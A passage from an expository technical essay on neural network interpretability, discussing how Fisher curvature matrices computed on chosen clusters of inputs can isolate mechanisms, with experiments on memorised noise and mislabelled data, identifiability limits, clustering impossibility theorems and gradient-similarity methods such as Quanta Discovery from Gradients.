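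It also reflects how sure the network is. For a small network with a yes-or-no output, Achille and colleagues show that an input's contribution to the Fisher is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes". An input at 50% counts about 25 times as much as one at 99%. Hard tasks therefore have large Fishers, and a mechanism that gives confident answers can show up only weakly in the Fisher, even on the task that depends on it.

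Similar Fishers did not guarantee that two tasks could share a network, either. When Achille and colleagues used the distance between Fishers to pick a ready-made network for each of 50 species tasks, the error was 43% higher than with the best possible choices. Always using the general ImageNet network gave an error only 30% higher. Adding a correction that favoured networks trained on more complex tasks reduced the distance method's excess error to 10%.

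### Clean and corrupted training data

The choice of inputs to average over can matter a great deal even within one task. Bernstein and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with some material it could only memorise. For one network they added 500 images of Gaussian noise with random labels, and for another they changed 10% of the training labels to wrong ones. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they had memorised all of this material.

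They computed the exact Fisher one layer at a time instead of using Merullo and colleagues' K-FAC approximation, so the hybrid directions that K-FAC creates could not interfere. They kept the part of the layer's weights along the top $k$ eigenvectors, set the rest to zero, and tested the network.

With the noise images, the first layer separated the two kinds of content well. At $k\approx45$ the network had nearly its full accuracy on CIFAR-10 but classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. The last layer did not separate them at any $k$. Accuracy on the ordinary and the noise images rose together, and about the top 5% of the directions held nearly everything needed for the predictions.

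With the wrong labels, the result depended on which images they used to compute the Fisher:

| Part of the network | Fisher from correctly labelled images | Fisher from the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Wrong labels fade first | Wrong labels fade first |
| Penultimate convolutional layer | Wrong labels fade first, and some true labels return | Much weaker separation |
| All layers together | Top directions favour the true task | Separation breaks down |

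The last row uses a block-diagonal matrix, which contains each layer's Fisher but leaves out the terms that link different layers. This puts the eigenvectors of all the layers in a single ranking.

By the averaging identity, the full matrix here is $0.9\,F_{\text{clean}}+0.1\,F_{\text{wrong}}$, so one input in ten was enough to spoil the separation. One possible reason is that the network is less confident in its memorised wrong answers, so those images contribute more than a tenth of the total curvature, but the experiments do not test this.

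The improvement also required a list of the false labels. Bernstein and colleagues had one because they had changed the labels themselves. Someone with an ordinary dataset would first have to find the mislabelled images, and could then just correct them. The experiment is good evidence that the right cluster gives a more useful matrix, but it doesn't show how to find that cluster.

In another experiment, the network memorised hidden rules instead of images. A three-block transformer received pairs $(x,y)$ with $y=w^\top x$ and had to infer the vector $w$ from the earlier pairs to predict the last $y$. This is called in-context learning, because the network picks up the rule from its input without any change to its weights. In all the training sequences, $w$ came from a fixed set of $M$ vectors. When $M$ was small, the network first improved on new vectors and then got worse as it memorised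 the training set.

Keeping only the top Fisher directions in the second block's MLP improved predictions on new vectors but worsened them on the training vectors. It recovered about half of the performance lost through the extra training. The same edit to any other component worsened both. Each training vector accounts for about $1/M$ of the sequences, so dilution affects it too, though less severely than it affects a single memorised image. A rule that many inputs share can thus end up at the bottom of a pooled spectrum.

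### Which inputs contribute to an eigenvector

Bernstein and colleagues have a simple way to tell whether a pooled eigenvalue is low because few inputs use the direction or because all of them use it weakly. For an eigenvector $v$, let $c_x=v^\top F_xv$ be the contribution of input $x$. The participation ratio is

$$\Psi=\frac{\left(\sum_x c_x\right)^2}{N\sum_x c_x^2}.$$

If every input contributes equally, $\Psi=1$. If only one input in a hundred contributes, and those that do contribute equally, $\Psi=0.01$.

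In the first layer of the network with noise images, the ratio fell by about a factor of ten from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Ordinary images dominated the top, and noise images contributed mostly at the bottom. In the network with wrong labels, correctly and wrongly labelled images contributed in a constant proportion across the spectrum.

That seems odd, because keeping the top directions of this same layer affected the two groups differently. A likely explanation is that the model processes a photograph of a cat labeled "truck" with the same edge detectors as any other picture, and needs something extra only to produce the wrong answer. An input's curvature reflects everything the model uses for its prediction, so sorting inputs by where their curvature lies can miss the one component that distinguishes them.

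Bernstein and colleagues also used clusters of a single input. They computed $F_x$ for one image, removed its top eigenvectors from the weights, and checked whether the network still classified that image correctly. With ten classes, $F_x$ has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, because the ten labels' weighted gradients sum to zero. Removing the top nine eigenvectors therefore removes every direction in which $F_x$ has nonzero curvature.

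Ordinary images survived this more often than noise images did. Mislabelled images went back to their true class more often than they kept the false one. The side effects on other images are just as informative:

| Nine directions removed for | Other images tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary image | CIFAR-10 training images | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| A noise image | CIFAR-10 training images | 100.0% | 100.0% |
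| A noise image | All noise images | 100.0% | 75.6% |
| A mislabelled image | All mislabelled images, scored on their false labels | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Removing one noise image's directions damaged performance on many of the other noise images but not on the ordinary training images, so the network did not store each noise image in a separate direction. This result is roughly what a shared mechanism should produce. The mislabelled images were not linked in this way. "Noise images" may therefore be a reasonable cluster for this network, while "mislabelled images" looks more like a list of unrelated exceptions, even though the experimenters defined both groups equally clearly.

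### A linear model of memorised labels

Bernstein and colleagues solve a linear model exactly to explain why removing low-curvature directions helps. Each input has $r$ informative features, which determine the correct label, and $d$ "barcode" features, which are random numbers with variance 1. The barcode is unrelated to the label but differs between examples, so the model can use it to identify individual examples. Some training labels have the wrong sign.

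Least squares fits both sets of features to $n$ training examples. In a finite sample the barcodes correlate with the label errors by chance, so the fit gives them nonzero coefficients. These help on the training data and hurt on new data. If we delete the barcode coefficients after fitting, the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled data falls by

$$\Delta R=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_\xi)\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

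where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_\xi)$ is the total variance of the label noise, and the formula holds when $n-r>d+1$. With 10 informative features, 500 barcode features and 1,000 examples, the fraction is 1.02, so the deletion saves about as much error as the label noise itself contains. With 10,000 examples the fraction is only 0.05.

The formula assumes we know which features are barcodes. In practice we would have to rank directions by curvature. For a linear model with squared loss, the Fisher depends only on the average outer product of the inputs, so high curvature means high variance. An informative feature stands out from the barcodes only if its variance is above $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$, which is 1.71 in the example with 1,000 examples. Below that threshold, its eigenvector mixes with the barcodes, so removing the low end of the spectrum also removes useful information. Bernstein and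 colleagues find that in this case it is best to keep every direction when few labels are wrong, and to cut somewhere in the middle when many are.

The linear model does not explain why the clean split helped, though. Its label errors are independent of its inputs, so the Fisher on correctly labelled examples is the same as the Fisher on all examples, apart from sampling noise. In the ResNet, the two matrices differed enough to change the result. The difference must come from something the linear model leaves out, such as gradients that depend on the network's own predictions.

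### Measuring flatness on a chosen source

All of these matrices describe an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the trained weights. The local learning coefficient describes a slightly larger one and uses no second derivatives. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to one component of a network and one source of data.

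Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $t$ of the trained network's loss. The coefficient measures how fast this volume shrinks when the tolerance is halved:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

For a single weight $v$ with loss $v^2$, the allowed interval has a width proportional to $\sqrt t$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. With loss $v^4$, the width is proportional to $t^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac14$. If the weight has no effect, $\lambda=0$. The Hessian at $v=0$ is zero in the last two cases, so it does not distinguish a weight with a small effect from one with no effect.

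The refinement consists of two choices. We let only the weights of one component move, and we compute the loss on whatever data we like. Nobody can measure the volume directly in a real network, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. They take gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the trained weights $w^*$, and record how far the loss rises on average:

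$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\right),$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling avoids weights with a high loss.

Wang and colleagues applied this to a language model with no MLPs and two layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Two heads in the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7, were induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. The two had almost the same coefficient on the full training distribution, but 1:6 had a much higher one on code from GitHub. This suggested that 1:6 specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they switched off each head and found the predictions that worsened most. For 1:6, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

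Splitting by source clearly succeeded here, since it revealed a difference between two parts of the network that the average over all the data had hidden, and a separate check supported it. But code was the exception among the sources tested. Wang and colleagues also measured the whole network's coefficient on abstracts from mathematics, physics, computer science and economics, on several human languages and on children's stories. Over the course of training, most of these curves had nearly the same shape as the curve for the original data and differed mainly in level.

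Text generated by a one-layer transformer turned out to be more useful than maths or economics abstracts, because it isolated a kind of computation rather than a topic. A one-layer transformer can capture only simple word patterns. Fairly early in the studied model's training, the coefficients on this text began to fall relative to those on ordinary text, including in some first-layer heads that still seemed to predict common word sequences. Further tests suggested that these heads no longer handled only simple sequences and had begun to support second-layer heads, one of which matched nested brackets.

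The method has drawbacks that a Fisher does not. It gives one number for a component the researcher has already picked, so it cannot find a direction inside an attention head. It also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss on the chosen data. Training minimises the average loss, so small changes to the weights might well improve predictions on code while worsening those on other text. Wang and colleagues add that they cannot verify the values in a transformer, although they have reason to trust the ranking of the heads.

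The same sampling can also score individual inputs. *Interpreting Complexity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tracks the loss on each image separately as the weights move. In a digit classifier with 10% wrong training labels, the mislabelled images had higher scores, and their loss records formed a separate group in a plot that didn't use the labels. This might help split the data cleanly without a list of errors. However, the plot compared mislabelled training images with test images that the network wasn't trained on, so the two groups differed in more than whether their labels were correct.

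### Mismatches between tasks and mechanisms

Arithmetic suits this approach in that it is easy to define and anyone can generate as many examples as they need. A person can do all of it with a few rules, but language models seem to use a large collection of partial tricks instead. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They replaced the activations of individual neurons with activations from other prompts, and found that about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

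Many of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded to an even operand or to an operand of a certain size. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to such a heuristic. No single heuristic gives the answer, but each slightly raises the probability of the right number, and together they usually make it the most likely output.

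To test this, they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell more on prompts where the heuristic applied than on other prompts. Even where it applied, the average fall was only 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%, partly because the other heuristics still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of a prompt's heuristics at once reduced accuracy far more.

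A Fisher computed on subtraction prompts would therefore average over dozens of heuristics, and the rarer ones would be faint for the same reason that rare mechanisms are faint in the pooled matrix. This may be part of why arithmetic suffered so much when Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions, although nobody has checked. Smaller clusters would not fully solve the problem, because even a single prompt uses several heuristics. Splitting by operator would not separate the heuristics cleanly either. Only about 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so the matrices for addition and subtraction prompts would probably share a good deal.

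The details call for caution because Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of heuristic by looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that people tend to see their own concepts in such patterns. A neuron also differs from a direction in weight space. Still, the knockout tests make it hard to believe that these models have a single mechanism for subtraction.

Tasks can also share mechanisms, which is easier to see in an artificial problem. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on strings of bits. Some of the bits are switches, and each switch selects its own group of the remaining bits. The network has to determine whether the number of ones in the selected group is odd or even. When several switches are on, the count covers all their groups combined. The problem has simple tasks, with one switch on, and composite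 tasks that combine them.

With four groups of four bits, 27 out of 40 networks learned the composite task when the training data also included the simple ones. When Michaud and colleagues trained on the composite task alone, with a limit of two billion examples, none of the 40 did. They suggest that the networks solve each group in the first hidden layer and combine the results in the second. If so, the composite task mostly reuses the mechanisms of the simple tasks, and a Fisher computed on its inputs would contain the directions of all four. But this explanation must be incomplete, because simple examples also helped networks with only one hidden layer.

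Tasks can end up sharing parts of a network even when they don't need to. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, each with its own switches and bits. They then removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore one family's composite task with a little retraining. Often, a little retraining could also restore part of the other family's composite task. How entangled the two tasks were depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks they could be separated cleanly. So how well a given split of the data matches a network's parts can vary widely between networks trained on the same data.

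This result is about neurons, so the two families may still occupy different directions across the neurons they share. If they do, splitting the data by family could separate them where removing neurons fails. But the most useful clusters in this problem would be the simple tasks, with one switch on at a time, and Michaud and colleagues knew those tasks because they had designed the problem. Real text and images have no such design to consult, so the obvious place to look for the right split is the curvature itself.

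## Why the right split cannot be read off the curvature alone

Choosing the clusters from the curvature runs into a circular argument:

1. The curvature of a cluster isolates a mechanism only if the inputs in the cluster share that mechanism.
2. To know that they share it, we have to know which inputs use the mechanism, and for that we have to know the mechanism.
3. So we need the method's result before we can use the method.

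Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, raise a closely related problem with circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that reproduce its behaviour on a task. Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring every connection on each example, averaging the scores over the dataset and keeping the top connections. Rai and colleagues object that this treats every example as an instance of the same computation, so it returns one circuit even when the model handles the examples in different ways.

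We can tell that inputs share a mechanism without knowing what the mechanism is, which weakens the argument that choosing the clusters is circular. Similarly, a teacher who finds the same odd mistake in two essays can tell that the pupils copied from one source without having seen that source. Outside information can also remove the circularity. For example, Bernstein and colleagues knew which training labels were wrong because they had changed them.

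*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) has the researcher choose the inputs to explain, then searches for a few simple pieces of the weight matrices that reproduce the network's outputs on those inputs. The method also needs a stream of ordinary training inputs, and it puts whatever only those ordinary inputs use into a catch-all component. Some mechanisms are active on both kinds of input, so choosing inputs by hand doesn't guarantee that any mechanism is specific to them.

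We can identify the right partition without outside information only if some property of the curvature favours it over the others. The pooled matrix has no such property, for two reasons.

### Every partition fits the pooled matrix

One natural idea is to look for the partition whose cluster matrices best reconstruct the pooled matrix, by minimising

$$\Big\lVert F-\sum_k p_kF_k\Big\rVert^2.$$

The averaging identity $\sum_k p_kF_k=F$ holds for any partition, so the error in reconstructing $F$ is always zero. With ten inputs, this is true of all 115,975 possible partitions.

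Rai and colleagues found a less trivial version of this problem in circuits. They took two tasks that a language model handles differently. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. They searched for a circuit on each task alone and on an equal mixture of the two, each time keeping the top 5% of the model's connections. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

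| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, so its scores did not show that it combined two mechanisms. Comparing its connections with those of the single-task circuits did show this. About 28% of its connections appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. But Rai and colleagues had to know which examples belonged to which task to make this comparison.

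### Rival mechanisms with the same pooled matrix

We might hope to do better by assuming that each mechanism is a single direction. For mechanism $k$, let $b_k$ be a vector along that direction whose squared length is the share of inputs that use the mechanism times their curvature. If each input uses one mechanism, and we make these vectors the columns of a matrix $B$, the pooled curvature is

$$F=\sum_k b_kb_k^\top=BB^\top.$$

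Now take any orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation or reflection and satisfies $QQ^\top=I$. Then

$$(BQ)(BQ)^\top=BQQ^\top B^\top=BB^\top=F.$$

The columns of $BQ$ are a different set of mechanisms with exactly the same pooled curvature. $Q$ has one free angle when there are two mechanisms and 499,500 when there are 1,000.

The pooled matrix of the two-weight example is equally compatible with all of these populations:

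| | One mechanism | The other mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The true pair | 90% of inputs, at 0° | 10% of inputs, at 60° |
| A rival | 65% of inputs, at 14° | 35% of inputs, at 161° |
| A rival with equal shares | 50% of inputs, at 19° | 50% of inputs, at 167° |
| The eigenvectors | 93% of inputs, at 3° | 7% of inputs, at 93° |

Every direction in the plane belongs to some pair that fits $F$. If we give a unit vector $v$ the share $1/(v^\top F^{-1}v)$, the rest of $F$ lies along a single other direction. The eigenvectors are the pair that is perpendicular.

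The pooled matrix determines the subspace that the mechanisms span, because the columns of $B$ and $BQ$ span the same subspace. Its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are directions that no mechanism uses, and Bushnaq and colleagues trace some of these to redundancy inside the network. If one activation in a layer is a fixed combination of the others on every training input, the curvature matrix has a zero eigenvalue for each neuron in the next layer. Pooled curvature can therefore narrow the search for mechanisms considerably, but it cannot locate them within the subspace they span.

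Picking whichever of the rival sets makes the most sense to us may not give us the right one. Researchers often interpret a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, reports that this often produces a plausible explanation even for a direction chosen arbitrarily.

### How much an imperfect split helps

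The circular argument also treats sharing a mechanism as all or nothing. In practice a cluster can be mostly right. Suppose that we try to collect the inputs that use the rare mechanism, but 20% of the resulting cluster uses the common one. The cluster's curvature is

$$0.8\,u_2u_2^\top+0.2\,u_1u_1^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.400&0.346\\0.346&0.600\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its leading eigenvector lies at about 53 degrees, 7 degrees from the true mechanism. The closest eigenvector of the pooled matrix was off by 33 degrees, so even this flawed cluster gives a much better estimate. The leading eigenvector lies at 57 degrees with 10% contamination and at 30 degrees with 50%.

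The flawed split might also be accurate enough for us to correct it. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and 20 of the 100 rare ones have swapped places with 20 common ones. The common cluster's leading direction is then within a degree of the correct one. We can reassign each input to the cluster whose leading direction has more of its curvature. Inputs that use the rare mechanism have 98% of their curvature along the 53-degree direction and about 26% along the other. Inputs that use the common mechanism have 36% along the 53-degree direction and nearly 100% along the other. One round of reassignment therefore puts every input in the right cluster. Algorithms that alternate between computing leading directions and reassigning inputs use the same idea. It would not work from a random split, because both clusters would have about the same leading direction.

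Low contamination is hard to achieve for rare mechanisms. Suppose a rule correctly sorts 95% of each kind of input. Out of 1,000 inputs, it puts 95 of the 100 rare ones in the rare cluster, along with 45 of the 900 common ones. The contamination is then 32%, and the leading direction is at 46 degrees. For a mechanism that one input in a thousand uses, the same rule would produce a rare cluster made up almost entirely of misplaced common inputs.

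The calculation also assumes that all inputs have the same total curvature. If the contaminating inputs have five times as much as the others, 20% contamination moves the direction to 25 degrees. Curvature could well differ this much, because inputs on which the network is unsure contribute more to the Fisher.

### What individual gradients add

The best reply to the circularity argument is that we don't have to start from the pooled matrix. Computing it requires the gradient of every input, and averaging discards most of the information in those gradients.

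In the two-weight example, 900 of the 1,000 gradients would lie along the line at 0 degrees and the other 100 along the line at 60 degrees. The rival pair at 14 and 161 degrees has the same average, but no gradients would lie along its two lines. Plotting the individual gradients would therefore rule out the rival pair and reveal the two clusters, even to someone who didn't know what either mechanism does.

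*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) gives evidence that separating examples by direction can reveal a skill that a coarser measure misses. It studies a small transformer that learns to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the examples by how their losses changed during training recovered the skills for the different digits of the answer, but not the skill of carrying, as no cluster contained more than 51% carries. Clustering by loss changes broken down by direction in weight space did reveal carrying. However, this method follows the network through training, so it uses more than the gradients at the final weights. The experimenters also knew which examples involved carrying, so they could tell that the clustering had worked.

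In general, we can write the gradient on an input as $g=Bz$, where $z_k$ is how much the input uses mechanism $k$. The mechanisms are identifiable if only one $B$ is consistent with the observed gradients, apart from the order and scale of its columns. Identifying them requires assumptions about $z$.

The simplest assumption is that each input uses one mechanism and each mechanism has its own low-dimensional subspace. Suppose these subspaces are planes in a much larger weight space. Three gradients from one plane are always linearly dependent (one is a combination of the others), but three gradients from two or more planes normally are not. We could therefore find the planes by testing gradients in sets of three, knowing only the dimension of the subspaces.

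If each input uses two mechanisms, its gradient lies in the plane spanned by those two mechanisms. The plane for mechanisms 1 and 2 meets the plane for mechanisms 1 and 3 in a line, and that line is the direction of mechanism 1. Mechanism 1 can be found this way only if it occurs in different combinations. If two mechanisms always occur together in a fixed proportion, their gradients lie along a single line, and no analysis of those gradients could separate them.

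When inputs use many mechanisms at once, the gradients may fill the whole space and leave no lines or planes to find. Whether the individual gradients help identify $B$ then depends on how the amounts $z_k$ are distributed. If the amounts are independent and standard normal, the rotated amounts $Q^\top z$ have the same distribution as $z$. Since $Bz=(BQ)(Q^\top z)$, the mechanisms in $B$ and those in $BQ$ produce the same distribution of gradients, so the individual gradients contain no more information about $B$ than the pooled matrix does.

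Other distributions can reveal the mechanisms. Suppose inputs use two perpendicular mechanisms independently, each in an amount of $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ on one input in ten and zero on the rest. The average squared gradient is 1 in every direction, so the pooled matrix is the identity and has no preferred directions. But the average fourth power of the gradient is 10 along either mechanism and only 6.5 halfway between them. For a Gaussian, it would be 3 in every direction. We can therefore find the mechanisms by looking for the directions with the largest fourth power.

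Under assumptions like these, we no longer need to know the mechanisms in advance to choose the clusters, but we do need to be right about how inputs use them. An algorithm that assumes one mechanism per input will return clusters even if every input uses twenty. It is also doubtful that real mechanisms are used independently, since a text that uses French verb endings usually uses French vocabulary too.

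The inputs may not fall into distinct groups. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for entity-binding prompts that asked about different objects in a list, from the first to the eighth. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and the eighth. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The two ends of the list seem to use different mechanisms, but these results give no indication of where to divide the positions between them.

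### The parallel with disentangled representations

Researchers in representation learning have faced a similar problem. They wanted networks to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape, colour and position, without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

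Their theorem shows that two or more independent factors $z$ with a known distribution can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new factors $f(z)$ that have the same distribution, with each new factor depending on all the old ones. One way to do this is to convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate the result and convert it back. Any images that came from $z$ could equally have come from $f(z)$, so we can't tell from the images alone which factors are the real ones.

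Unlike the argument about $Q$, this also covers non-Gaussian factors. It doesn't refute the reply from individual gradients, though, because $f$ is nonlinear and the model $g=Bz$ allows only linear mixing. Locatello and colleagues mention the classic result from independent component analysis that independent non-Gaussian sources are identifiable from linear mixtures, but add that nonlinear mixtures generally don't determine their sources. A mechanism is therefore recoverable partly because it is represented as a direction or subspace of the weights. If real mechanisms follow curved paths through weight space, the linear result no longer guarantees that they can be recovered.

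Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done, because the real world may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method must then make assumptions about both the model and the data, and they want researchers to state them. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. Anyone comparing partitions could face the same problem, because the available scores may not identify the right candidate even if it is among those compared.

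### Why more clusters always look simpler

A cluster that isolates one mechanism should have a simple curvature matrix, with most of its curvature along a few directions. This suggests scoring a partition by the average leading eigenvalue of its clusters,

$$S=\sum_k p_k\,\lambda_{\max}(F_k).$$

However, splitting a cluster can never lower this score. If $v$ is the cluster's leading eigenvector, the cluster's curvature along $v$ is the average of its parts' curvatures along $v$, and each part's leading eigenvalue is at least as large as its own curvature along $v$. The partition with one input per cluster therefore always attains the best possible score, but that partition does not show what the inputs share.

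In the two-weight example with 1,000 inputs, the whole dataset scores 0.927, while the correct split and a split into 1,000 single-input clusters both score 1. The two splits tie because inputs that use the same mechanism have identical gradients in this example. If those gradients varied even slightly, the single-input clusters would score higher than the correct split.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the same failure in sparse dictionary learning, a popular way to break a network's activations into a few entries from a learned list. Making the list longer and the selection sparser reduces the error, but in the limit each data point gets its own entry.

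We can prevent this by subtracting a penalty $c$ for each cluster. In the example, the correct split then scores highest for any $c$ between 0 and 0.073. But if only 1% of inputs used the mechanism at 60 degrees, separating them would raise the score by only 0.0075. With a penalty of 0.01, we would therefore find the mechanism if 10% of inputs used it but miss it if 1% did. So the penalty partly determines how rare a mechanism we can find, and we can't work out from the curvature where to set that limit.

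### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

People sometimes cite a well-known theorem as proof that no clustering method can be right. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered rules that take the distances between every pair of points and return a partition. He asked for three properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the partition.
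- Richness: every partition is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if we shrink distances within the clusters and stretch distances between them, the partition stays the same.

No rule has all three properties. Consider prompts about addition, subtraction and French. A rich rule must be able to return two clusters, arithmetic and French, and also three, with addition and subtraction apart. Consistency implies that it returns either partition whenever the distances within that partition's clusters are small enough and the distances between them are large enough. Now put the prompts of each kind extremely close together, addition at a moderate distance from subtraction, and French far from both. We can choose these distances so that the rule returns two clusters. If we then multiply them all by a large number, addition and subtraction are far enough apart, and the prompts of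 each kind still close enough together, that the rule must return three clusters. But scale invariance requires it to return two, as before.

Kleinberg also showed that a rule can have any two of the three properties. Fixing the number of clusters gives up richness, and joining all points closer than a fixed distance gives up scale invariance. A researcher who sorts gradients into clusters has to make a choice of this kind, as with the penalty.

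The theorem leaves open whether the mechanisms can be recovered. It doesn't refer to a true partition, and it requires a rule to behave well on every possible set of distances, whereas a method for finding mechanisms needs to work only on the gradients that networks produce. Consistency is also not obviously desirable. Pulling the points of a cluster closer together can turn one loose group into two tight ones, which a good method should separate. Kleinberg considered a weaker condition that allows clusters to split in this way. Some rules satisfy both this condition and scale invariance, and can still return every partition except the one that puts each point in its own cluster. That exception doesn't matter here, because that partition is useless and the penalty has to exclude it anyway.

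Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that Kleinberg's impossibility result comes largely from how he set up the problem. They score partitions instead of requiring a single answer. If distances shrink within clusters and grow between them, a partition's score must not fall, but another partition's score may rise more and overtake it. Their versions of the three properties are compatible. One score that satisfies all three uses a representative point for each cluster and compares each point's distance to the nearest representative with its distance to the second nearest. It is therefore reasonable to compare partitions of gradients by a score, although a high score does not prove that a cluster's members share a mechanism.

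Another option is to return a tree of nested clusters, with addition and subtraction as branches of arithmetic, which avoids choosing between the coarse partition and the fine one. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that uncountably many such methods satisfy natural versions of Kleinberg's properties. Many of these methods produce incompatible trees, but they all give the same clusters when those clusters are far enough apart. The choice of method therefore matters much less if a network's gradients fall into well-separated groups, which we can check by measuring how similar the gradients of different inputs are.

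## Splitting the data by gradient similarity

Gradients should point in similar directions when two predictions rely on the same weights in the same way, and should be nearly perpendicular when the predictions rely on different weights. So we can look for inputs that share a mechanism by grouping inputs with similar gradients. The usual measure is the cosine similarity $\hat g_i\cdot\hat g_j$, where $\hat g_i$ is the gradient on input $i$ divided by its length.

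### The similarity matrix and the empirical Fisher

Stack the $N$ per-example gradients as the rows of a matrix $M$, with one column for each of the $D$ weights. We can multiply this matrix by its own transpose in two ways:

$$MM^\top\quad(N\times N),\qquad \tilde F=\frac1N M^\top M\quad(D\times D).$$

The entries of the first matrix are the dot products $g_i\cdot g_j$, so it records how similar every pair of inputs is. The second matrix is the empirical Fisher. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $\tilde F$ with a nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $M^\top Mv=N\lambda v$, and multiplying both sides by $M$ gives

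$$MM^\top(Mv)=N\lambda\,(Mv).$$

So $Mv$ is an eigenvector of the similarity matrix with eigenvalue $N\lambda$. Likewise, if $u$ is an eigenvector of the similarity matrix with a nonzero eigenvalue, $M^\top u$ is an eigenvector of the Fisher. The two matrices therefore have the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from the factor $N$. Entry $i$ of $Mv$ is $g_i\cdot v$, the component of input $i$'s gradient along $v$.

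If each of 1,000 inputs in the two-weight example has a gradient of length 1 along its mechanism, the similarity matrix contains a 1 for each pair that shares a mechanism and a 0.5 for every other pair. Its nonzero eigenvalues are 927 and 73, a thousand times those of the pooled matrix. Along the two pooled eigenvectors, every common input has components 0.999 and −0.051, and every rare input has components 0.543 and 0.840. The pooled eigenvectors still don't match the mechanisms, but the inputs fall on two separate points when plotted by these components.

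Clustering inputs by gradient and then computing each cluster's curvature uses the same information twice. Suppose gradients of length 1 are spread evenly over every angle from 0 to 180 degrees, so they form no groups. The pooled matrix has two eigenvalues of 0.5. If we split the inputs into two clusters at 90 degrees, each cluster's matrix has eigenvalues of 0.82 and 0.18, and the two leading eigenvectors lie at 45 and 135 degrees. Each cluster appears to have a dominant direction, but only because of where we made the cut. A fair test needs data that wasn't used to choose the clusters.

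Cosine similarity also depends on the signs of the gradients, but curvature doesn't. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions with a single output $f$, which determines the probability $p$ of "yes". The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\nabla f$ if the right answer is "yes" and $p\,\nabla f$ if it is "no". Two inputs that use the same weights but have different right answers can therefore have a cosine similarity of −1, even though their curvature matrices are proportional. The squared cosine seems a better choice for computing curvature, since it measures the overlap between $\hat g_i\hat g_i^\top$ and $\hat g_j\hat g_j^\top$.

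### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used gradient similarity to look for the skills of a language model. They conjectured that a model's knowledge consists of discrete units, which they called quanta, such as a stored fact or a small algorithm. Larger models would perform better because they have learned more of these units. To find some of them, they proposed a method called Quanta Discovery from Gradients:

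1. Choose 10,000 tokens from a large text collection called the Pile that the model predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means a probability above 90%.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token and divide it by its length.
3. Convert each cosine similarity to an angular similarity, $1-\arccos(\hat g_i\cdot\hat g_j)/\pi$. This is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
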